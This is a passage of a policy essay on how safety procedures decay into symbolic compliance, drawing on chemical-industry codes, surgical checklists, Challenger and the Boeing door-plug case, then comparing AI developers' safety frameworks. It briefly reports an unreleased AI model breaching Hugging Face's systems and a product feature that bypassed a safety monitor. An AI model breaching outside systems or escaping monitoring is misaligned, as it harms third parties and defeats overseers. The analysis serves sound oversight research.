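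To deal with this choice, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at the circumstances of each firm's other plants. Suppose a company has plants in New Jersey and Louisiana, and the New Jersey authorities press it to pollute less. Joining the code now costs the company less, since it has to clean up in New Jersey anyway. If it joins, the Louisiana plant also becomes a member, though nothing else has changed there. Any change in that plant's pollution is then more likely to be due to the code. The method assumes that the pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant only through membership. This would be false if engineers in New Jersey developed a cleaner process and passed it on to Louisiana, so the researchers ran statistical tests of the assumption.

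With this correction, and after adjusting for plant size, earlier pollution and other factors, they found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to similar non-member plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining the code cancelled out roughly a year's decline. A small group of plants polluted less because of the code, but a much larger group polluted more. These figures come from a working paper. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), uses a larger sample of 3,278 plants.

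Members did no better than similar plants in any period studied, so the code probably never reduced pollution much, even at first, though members kept filing their reports.

It is less clear why pollution would rise. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research suggesting that members of such programmes may face fewer government inspections, and that membership may discourage boycotts. If that happened here, the code weakened existing oversight without replacing it with anything effective. The same risk would arise at Larkfield if a regulator inspected it less often because it had published an impressive safety framework. The public could then be worse off even if the framework were useful in itself.

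### When the law requires a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that, like Responsible Care, required each plant to review how it used toxic chemicals, set its own goals for reducing the risk, and choose its own procedures for meeting them. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at just over 31,000 plants across the country. Plants under the new laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste in the first place.

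The contrast with Responsible Care suggests that a requirement to plan can do some good when the state imposes it. Plants couldn't avoid these laws by leaving a trade association, and ignoring them was illegal. But states didn't adopt these laws at random. Bennear had data on the same plants over several years, which helps account for differences between states that stay constant, but helps less if a state was becoming stricter about pollution in several ways at once.

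The data are also a problem, because researchers who study toxic releases mostly rely on a national inventory to which plants report their own figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* examines state programmes of the same period and finds that giving regulators more ability to monitor plants could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators could verify the reports. A plant that expects someone to check its figures may start to report pollution that it previously left out, which makes its record worse even if its pollution stays the same.

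This also affects the studies of Responsible Care, because they used the same inventory. If membership made firms report their releases more honestly, that could explain part of the apparent rise of 7% to 9%. Bennear checked for one form of under-reporting by seeing whether plants under the planning laws had begun to report fewer chemicals.

Larkfield should expect a similar effect when it introduces a new review. Suppose the deployment team has ten minor incidents a quarter and reports four of them. If a reviewer starts comparing the team's reports with the system logs, the team might have only eight incidents and report all of them. The number of reported incidents would double even though the team had fewer incidents, and a chief executive who saw only the reported number might cancel the review.

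Planning may have helped because engineers found savings once they had to look for them. A plant that discovers it is buying more solvent than it needs can cut both its costs and its pollution. The savings give it a reason to keep the change, so some of the benefit would last without supervision. King and Lenox make the related point that codes spread good practice more easily when the practice is also profitable. However, the easiest savings would probably appear in the first plan, and later plans could become copies of it.

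Much of a deployment team's safety work offers no such reward, because the harm it prevents would fall on outsiders. Larkfield therefore can't count on self-interest to keep that work going.

### Ticked boxes in operating theatres

Symbolic compliance is difficult to measure because the records that would normally show a missed step are unreliable. Some of the clearest measurements come from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a safety checklist that surgical teams now use in much of the world. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, and each time somebody reads out items such as the patient's identity, known allergies and expected blood loss.

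*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many studies have linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but others found no benefit. It also cites evidence that patients do better when teams carry out the checklist thoroughly. A study that records only whether a hospital has adopted the checklist could therefore group teams that use it properly with teams that barely use it.

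Møller and colleagues compared checklist records with sound and video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital from August to October 2021. A nurse ticked off the hospital's 28-item checklist on a computer. According to the records, teams completed 89% of the items, or about 25 in a typical operation, but the recordings showed that they completed 47%, or about 13.

If the hospital had counted only the pauses, it would have found perfect compliance for the first two and missed most of this. The second pause typically lasted about 40 seconds, and teams covered fewer than half of its eight items. For the first pause, the records fell into two groups. In 31 operations the nurse had ticked nearly everything, including the patient's risk of airway problems and serious blood loss. In the other 14, most of the anaesthetist's items were blank, though these incomplete records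 may well have been the more accurate ones.

Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. If a nurse silently read about an allergy in the patient's file, the item was counted as missing, so a missing item could still have been checked. But the checklist is partly meant to make sure the whole team knows about the allergy, which silent reading doesn't do. The staff had also agreed to the recording and may have been more careful than usual. The study covers one operating theatre and is too small to show whether the missing items harmed anyone.

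Hospitals in Colorado reported using the surgical safety checklist as standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. Trained observers then recorded 854 cases at ten hospitals for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015). The study found that compliance was suboptimal and varied between surgical specialties.

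Many hospitals rely on measures that take less work. In *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022) analysed reports from 12 hospitals, each covering at least 200 operations. The hospitals recorded whether teams had applied each of the checklist's three sections. This measure could reveal a team that had skipped a whole section, but the teams in Copenhagen would have scored well on it.

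A false record can do more harm than a blank one. A manager who learns that teams complete 47% of a checklist will probably investigate, but if the record shows 89%, she will probably turn to another problem. Symbolic compliance therefore removes a safeguard and reduces the chance that anyone notices. At Larkfield, a form that the team fills in after the event could stop the chief executive from asking questions she would have asked without it.

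Larkfield could test its own records as the Copenhagen researchers did. The release system logs which tests ran and for how long, and the advisory group could record its meetings. Someone outside the team could pick ten releases and compare each ticked item with this evidence. If a form described an hour of discussion but the recording lasted six minutes, that would be a warning sign. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes a less technical method used at University Hospital Graz. Independent observers followed surgical teams through all three pauses on selected days and reported possible improvements after each audit day.

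### Which procedures lasted

Organizations seem to keep up the visible steps of a procedure much longer than the work behind them. Thirteen years after the checklist appeared, the teams in Copenhagen still held the first two pauses every time. Chemical companies went on submitting their self-assessments for years, although on average their plants cut pollution no faster than similar plants outside the code. A developer that still has all its forms and meetings after ten years would therefore learn little from that about whether they work.

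Some steps lasted better than others. In Copenhagen, teams left out the last pause in nine of the 45 operations. That pause comes when the operation is over and nothing has to wait for it, whereas the pause before the incision comes when the team is already standing around the patient and can't go further without the surgeon. Møller and colleagues also noticed that teams confirmed the patient's identity and the planned procedure more consistently during the pause before the incision than at the other pauses. Everyone in the room can see why those checks matter, and they take a few seconds.

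These are inferences from one small study, but they fit Larkfield's experience. The signature on L4's release survived because the launch couldn't go ahead without it. The morning queue had no such protection, since L4 kept running whether or not anybody read the queue.

Procedures also seem more likely to work when someone has the power to enforce them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses nuclear power plants in the United States. The institute had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the government's nuclear regulator, which could then inspect the plant. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Two cases are too few to show how much safer the industry became, but plant managers knew that a bad assessment might reach a regulator that could close their plant. A chemical company that reported slow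 progress under Responsible Care could expect an offer of help instead.

Larkfield could make the queue more like the pause before an incision by having its systems refuse new customers whenever more than 500 conversations are waiting. The sales staff would then act as a fire alarm, since they would have a strong commercial motive to complain within hours if the analysts disappeared. However, an analyst under pressure could reopen sales by clicking through 500 conversations without reading them, so someone would still have to reread a sample of what she had cleared.

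## Accident investigations and court cases

The long-run studies show practice moving away from procedures, but they rarely show how the people involved came to accept the change. Accident investigators can often reconstruct how that happened, because they can obtain internal records and question the staff. Judges sometimes see similar records when shareholders sue a company's directors after a disaster.

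### How a departure becomes normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. NASA engineers had known for years that gas was eroding these seals. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, explains how they and their managers came to see the erosion as acceptable. Vaughan, a sociologist, calls this the normalisation of deviance.

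When engineers first found erosion in the shuttle's O-ring seals, they reported it as a possible danger, looked for the cause and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and returned safely. The next time, the engineers compared the damage with what NASA had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed no erosion. Slightly worse damage looked like a small step, and once managers had accepted it, it became the baseline for the next decision. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings so it could keep flying.

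The same thing could happen to L4's filter. Suppose Larkfield approves each new model's filter if it stops at most two fewer staged attacks than the last one approved. L4's filter stopped 96 out of 100, so the filters for the next four models could pass with 94, 92, 90 and 88. In about 15 months, the number of attacks that get through would triple from 4 to 12 without any single decision looking reckless at the time.

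Vaughan's *System Effects* compares *Challenger* with *Columbia*, the shuttle that NASA lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it. Before both accidents, flights with damage were often followed by flights with less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, and others happened so often that they seemed to confirm the shuttle was working as predicted.

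NASA's 24 shuttle launches without a loss before *Challenger* were weak evidence of safety, as ten clean releases at Larkfield would be. If each launch had a 3% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 48% chance of completing all 24 without one.

Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA's staff followed every procedure, and Vaughan thinks this helped to convince them that it was safe to fly. NASA also had plenty of oversight. Its Flight Readiness Review had four levels, and anyone could attend and challenge the engineers' risk assessments. But the reviewers relied on the project groups for their data and analysis, so they ratified the decision to fly with damage. NASA's internal safety staff couldn't run independent tests, and an outside safety panel inspected only infrequently.

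Larkfield's advisory group would be in the same position if it saw only the deployment team's own report. Having a second or third committee read that report would help little, but a reviewer who could run her own attacks on the filter might notice it getting worse.

After the *Challenger* accident, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Seventeen years later, investigators of the *Columbia* accident found that the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

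### Practical drift

In 1994, two US Air Force fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains the accident partly through practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

In Snook's account, planners write rules for an entire operation with the worst case in mind. On most days the units work separately and some of the rules seem unnecessary, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the local version as the normal way to do the job. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules. This assumption can be wrong for years without causing harm, until the units suddenly depend on one another.

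Suppose Larkfield's safety staff stop rerunning tests on small updates because they assume the deployment team always runs them. The deployment team then starts skipping the tests because it assumes the safety staff will rerun them. Both groups save time, and neither learns that the other has stopped testing until a small update contains a serious fault.

An auditor who compared Larkfield's written rules with its practice would find the skipped tests, which are an example of Snook's mechanism. The same audit might have missed Vaughan's mechanism at NASA, because staff were following the procedure while their idea of acceptable damage changed. To catch that change, someone has to compare each decision with the original standard as well as with the previous decision.

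### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug fell off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the aircraft climbed through about 14,800 feet. The plug is a section of cabin wall that fills an opening where another version of the aircraft has an exit. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate manufacturers, traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025) concludes that the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upward were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

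Boeing's procedure for removing parts applied whenever someone disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. It required a removal record, which cancelled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps for restoring the installation and specified who had to sign for each one. A quality inspector had to sign last.

In September 2023, workers needed to open the door plug to reach five faulty rivets beside it. On 17 September, an entry in Boeing's tracking system reminded staff to write a removal record before removing anything. By the next morning someone had opened the plug, which meant taking out the bolts, but nobody had created the record. The employee who usually did this job was on leave, and none of the door team on duty had ever opened a plug. Someone closed the plug the following evening, when no door staff were working, and didn't put the bolts back.

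Because there was no removal record, no inspector knew that the plug needed checking. The inspector who signed off the rivet work on 20 September told the NTSB that she had verified the earlier signatures and hadn't looked at the aircraft. By then, interior panels covered the plug. Investigators never established who had opened or closed it.

Boeing therefore had both a standing procedure and an inspection, but the inspection depended on paperwork from the people whose work it covered, so a single omission disabled both. Larkfield has the same weakness if its safety staff learn about changes to L4 only when the product staff submit a form. Nobody submitted one for the feature that bypassed the monitor. An automatic alert for any new route to the model would have been a better trigger for a review.

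The NTSB found that compliance problems had been documented for at least ten years. Boeing substantively revised the procedure 11 times between 2013 and 2023. By the time Boeing built this aircraft, the procedure was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than instructions about when a record was necessary. One executive said that when employees didn't follow the procedure, Boeing clarified it or added information, which made it steadily more complex. In July 2023, less than two months before the plug was opened, Boeing reminded all employees of the documentation rules.

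The NTSB couldn't tell whether the person who opened the plug had forgotten the rule, misunderstood it or ignored it, so this isn't a clear case of normalisation or practical drift. The case does show that a company can make a procedure worse by repeatedly trying to repair it. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers, which made it riskier to rely on a document that was hard to use.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which cited the removal procedure. Yet the FAA and Boeing had dealt with 16 compliance cases involving that procedure since 2018, and inspectors knew about its history. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's systems for planning audits and keeping records couldn't identify such a recurring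 problem. The FAA normally destroyed violation records five years after closing a case.

The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. NTSB member Graham doubted that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even if someone had created the record. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that Boeing could have relied on the procedure if its staff had followed it. It also shows that auditors can miss a fault they already know about, even over 76 audits.

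Boeing and its supplier have since designed a door plug that depends less on workers' memory. Extra devices hold it in place if the bolts are missing, and workers can't install the interior panels until those devices are engaged. Removed bolts hang from cords, so a passer-by can see that they aren't in place. The design was still awaiting certification in May 2025. It is similar to a release gate that checks for a completed test instead of a signature, and it should reduce the inspections needed for this one fault.

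### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA also delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers. Under an arrangement called organization designation authorization, it lets a unit of the manufacturer's own employees carry out tasks on the agency's behalf, such as checking whether a design meets the rules.

This gives the FAA access to expertise that would be expensive to duplicate. But the staff in such a unit check their colleagues' work and depend on the company for their careers, and Tirole expects collusion in that situation. The FAA supervises the unit, so delegation changes what the agency has to check but doesn't remove the need for checking.

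In 2015, Boeing and the FAA settled several allegations about quality and certification, and Boeing agreed, among other things, to set up an internal audit system for its certification unit. This meant the FAA relied partly on Boeing to audit the Boeing employees who checked the company's designs. The NTSB didn't attribute the loss of the door plug to this arrangement, because the fault arose during production.

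### Directors who must set up a system and pay attention to it

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide what duties their directors owe. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision, directors can be liable if they act in bad faith by making no attempt to set up a reporting system for an important risk, or if they have a system but deliberately ignore its warnings.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder of an ice-cream maker to pursue a claim that the company's board had failed to monitor food safety. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* explains that the court considered food safety "mission critical" for that company. Boeing's shareholders made a similar argument about aircraft safety after two 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board.

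In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) ruled that Boeing's shareholders had made a sufficient case to proceed on both of their oversight claims against the board. Their complaint alleged that none of the board's five standing committees was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and that a former director had said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" it. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the shareholders alleged that the board had no adequate way to oversee safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the first crash and the second.

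Zurn was deciding only whether the suit could continue, not whether these allegations were true. The defendants later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

Larkfield's directors could be liable on the first ground if they had never arranged to hear about L4's safety. Suppose instead that they receive quarterly reports showing 400 unread conversations, then 4,000, then 40,000. If they understand the danger and deliberately do nothing, the reports won't protect them. Delaware law therefore doesn't let a board treat a reporting system as a full substitute for its own attention.

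However, the duty is narrow and usually hard for shareholders to enforce. Because they sue on the company's behalf, they must first set out specific facts suggesting that a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, which Zurn called "extremely difficult". The claim requires bad faith, not just poor judgment. Any damages go to the company for its losses rather than to the people who were hurt.

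The same court dismissed another oversight suit against Boeing's board in August 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) explains that the company's records showed that the board engaged in monitoring and had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that Boeing benefited from having recorded the diagnosis of each risk, the person responsible and the response.

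Records like these can help directors follow up on a problem, but they also give a company a legal reason to improve its minutes, which could encourage symbolic compliance. Because the court looks for bad faith, directors can win even if their oversight didn't work.

### Procedures that held

Accident investigators start with a failure and work backwards, so they see few of the cases in which a procedure worked. NASA did stop shuttle flights to fix clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Vaughan's account is therefore about ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and it doesn't imply that the reviews were useless.

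The NTSB's report includes unusually good information about Boeing's other door plugs. Company records showed that workers had opened or removed a plug 62 earlier times since 2018, each time with a removal record. After the accident, airlines inspected the plugs on 169 other aircraft and found the bolts in place on all of them. One failure in 63 openings would be a failure rate of 1.6%. The true rate could be higher, because neither the company's search nor the inspections would have revealed a plug that workers opened without a record and then closed correctly.

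Comparisons with companies that had no accident are even harder to find. Suppose employees often break a safety rule at 90 out of 100 factories, and accidents happen at three of the 100 at random, unrelated to the rule-breaking. Investigators would still have a 73% chance of finding broken rules at all three. Court cases have a similar bias, since shareholders seldom sue over a risk that did no damage.

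Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. On the evening the door plug was closed, Boeing employees discussing how to restore the cabin interior exchanged a photograph that shows three of the places where bolts were missing. Anyone who sees the picture now knows where to look, but the employees had no record that the bolts had been removed.

Larkfield could reduce both biases by investigating some ordinary releases as thoroughly as it investigates incidents. It could give reviewers the logs from ten releases, only some of which had led to harm, and ask them to identify the dangerous ones before they learned the outcomes. If they flagged the harmless releases as often as the harmful ones, the warning signs that seem obvious after an incident would be poor predictors of the next incident.

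## What AI developers' safety procedures require and who checks them

Several AI developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can study the rules before an accident happens, without hindsight bias. A framework shows what a developer has promised, though its staff may do more or less than that. It also shows who has the authority to decide on a release, who checks that decision, and what is required to change the promise.

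### Who decides

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each model. Its experts draft the report and their colleagues look for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors.

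OpenAI dated version 2 of its Preparedness Framework 15 April 2025, and in August 2026 it announced a rewrite. The two frameworks compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts an assessment | The three-to-six-month cycle, or a model that is significantly more capable or risky than earlier ones | Possible dangerous capabilities in one of three tracked areas |
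| Who recommends | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership |
| Who can overrule | The board and the trust must approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks; otherwise they hear afterwards | Leadership can override the advisory group, and a board committee oversees decisions |
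| Internal deployment | Covered if a model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models | Covered, including the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend |
| Who verifies compliance | Internal reviewers, and a third party about once a year | The board committee, with outside evaluators under a separate agreement |

In both companies, executives make the final decision and specialists advise them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. Decisions would then need the group's approval as well as the executives'. The change would also give executives a stronger reason to fill the group with people who agree with them.

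Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, proposes changes to the company's scaling policy, interprets its wording and receives reports of violations. Fama and Jensen would expect an organisation to separate these jobs. The policy limits the conflict of interest by letting staff report violations to at least one executive outside the officer's chain of command, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

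Both frameworks cover internal deployment, but an assessment can come late. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If Larkfield made that finding in week three, when its engineers started using L4, the public might not read the analysis until week seven. Other checks can come earlier, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the review before internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use.

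Google DeepMind has extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover internal deployment, manipulation of people and misalignment (an AI system pursuing unintended goals). However, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a deployment independently of its executives. The institute also recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its own framework. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so a model can cross a threshold without anyone having to act.

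### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier framework came much closer to setting conditions that a model had to meet before deployment. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had implemented the required safeguards and assessed the model again. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

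Anthropic (2026) replaced this framework with version 3.0 on 24 February and gives two reasons in the new text. First, it had found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid and couldn't yet specify which tests would identify dangerous capabilities, so it now prefers to require a convincing argument that a model is safe. Second, it argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the less careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

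The first reason supports flexible safeguards but doesn't require giving up a pause. Larkfield could let its experts choose how to protect L4 and still forbid a launch until those experts were satisfied with the protections.

The argument from competition depends on how many customers would move to a rival and how much more dangerous the rival's models are. Suppose L4 would cause 10 units of harm, while a rival's model would cause 20 if it served all the same customers. If Larkfield pauses and everyone switches, total harm rises by 10. If only 40% switch, the rival's model causes 8 units and the pause reduces harm by 2. This example leaves out Larkfield's safety research, which Anthropic would count as a further loss. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears hasn't yet arisen, so it changed the rule based on a forecast.

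One critic in the online discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* objected that the earlier policy read as an unconditional commitment. The critic argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if others did, it could have said so from the start. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Their reasons may differ, but outsiders can no longer rely on such a pledge from any of the four companies.

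Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Clear evidence about every competitor would be hard to get. Even if Anthropic were 90% sure that each of four rivals was far behind, and these judgments were independent, it could be only 66% sure that all four were.

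Executives can also be more careful than their rules require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This is evidence against reading the new policy as permission to do nothing. However, outsiders now have to guess what the executives will think, whereas under the old rule they could have predicted a delay from a model's capabilities and safeguards alone.

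### Rules that keep moving

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object while the old rule still applies. McCubbins and colleagues saw that time as the main benefit of notice and delay.

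Anthropic made some revisions after missing its own requirements. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and those in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to rush. It also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better.

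A three-day delay is trivial, and staff may learn more from two careful tests a year than from four poor ones. But a developer that relaxes each rule after missing it will soon comply with all of them only because they require less. Anthropic makes its revisions easier to check by publishing the old text, a list of changes and its reasons for them.

The threshold for automated research, which concerns AI systems that could greatly speed up the development of other AI systems, has been particularly hard to define. Anthropic considers it crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

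"Doubling" here means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, so their models advance as if computing power had grown ninefold. Two years at that rate would give 81-fold growth, so the threshold would require about that much growth in one year, rather than 18-fold growth.

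Version 3.4 also clarified the baseline, so that AI tools don't cross the threshold by keeping overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Suppose growth would fall to threefold a year without AI tools because other sources of progress had run out, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since two years at threefold also make ninefold, but overall progress hasn't sped up. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. That fits the stated purpose, but AI could be doing much of the work of building new models before the rule takes effect.

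Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for investors on 10 November 2026. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it wrote that its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold on its own. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. The wording "observe or expect" lets the company act before slow-moving data confirm the trend, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast that the company keeps partly confidential.

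### Measuring risk against rivals

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlights a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has a related procedure for what it calls marginal risk, the risk that its own models add to the risk others already create.

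Suppose rivals' models already enable 1,000 attackers to break into well-defended networks, and releasing Larkfield's L4 would raise the number to 1,050. Larkfield could argue that L4 accounts for only the additional 50, even if L4 alone would be enough to help all 1,050. Each rival can make the same argument about its own model, and if all the developers accept it, none of them takes responsibility for the first 1,000.

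The argument is sometimes right, since withholding L4 would stop only 50 attackers. Anthropic therefore permits the argument but adds a check. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead and the industry's overall risk is high, the company must describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report, which otherwise doesn't need their approval. This standing procedure requires more oversight when executives have the most convenient excuse, but it relies on them to recognise that they are using that excuse.

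### Practice ahead of the rulebook

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement came after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company first outlined in its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards, not just a response to the breach.

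OpenAI changed its practice before it finished rewriting the framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company paused some work, isolated other work from outside networks, and required closer monitoring of advanced models that can use external tools. Automated tools now examine suspicious activity, and OpenAI designed the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

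In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for the documentation the company thinks developers should require before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, it was describing isolated environments for models in research, and alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use.

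A developer shouldn't wait for a finished document before it isolates a dangerous model. But the sequence is evidence against relying on written rules alone to govern deployment. People at OpenAI had to notice that the existing rules were inadequate, stop work that those rules may have allowed, and decide what to require instead.

According to the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Version 2's sections on safeguards had also not specified a level of assurance, or how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. If the 100 staged attacks on L4's filter were a random sample of what real attackers would try, its score of 96 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 90% to 98%. A rule that requires only a "sufficient" filter leaves the advisory group to decide whether 90% would be acceptable and whether 100 attacks are enough to test the filter.

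### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria and gives reasons for all 780 scores. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

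The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria. To illustrate with two criteria, suppose one developer scores 80% on risk officers and 10% on audits, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 45%, but a third developer that copied the better practice from each would average 80%.

The difference was greatest for governance, where the hypothetical company scored 75% and the median company 20%. Companies can't easily claim that better governance is impossible, because some of their competitors have promised it. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

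The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Safety framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
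| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic kept the highest grade for its framework even though the panel criticised the February rewrite. A company can lead a ranking while its commitments get weaker, so anyone tracking a developer should also compare its current commitments with its earlier ones.

The two assessments agree on who leads, but they aren't independent, because both divide frameworks into the same four parts, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. If that division leaves out something important, both could miss it. The benchmark from older industries may also require numbers that nobody can yet estimate well, and the 2025 researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

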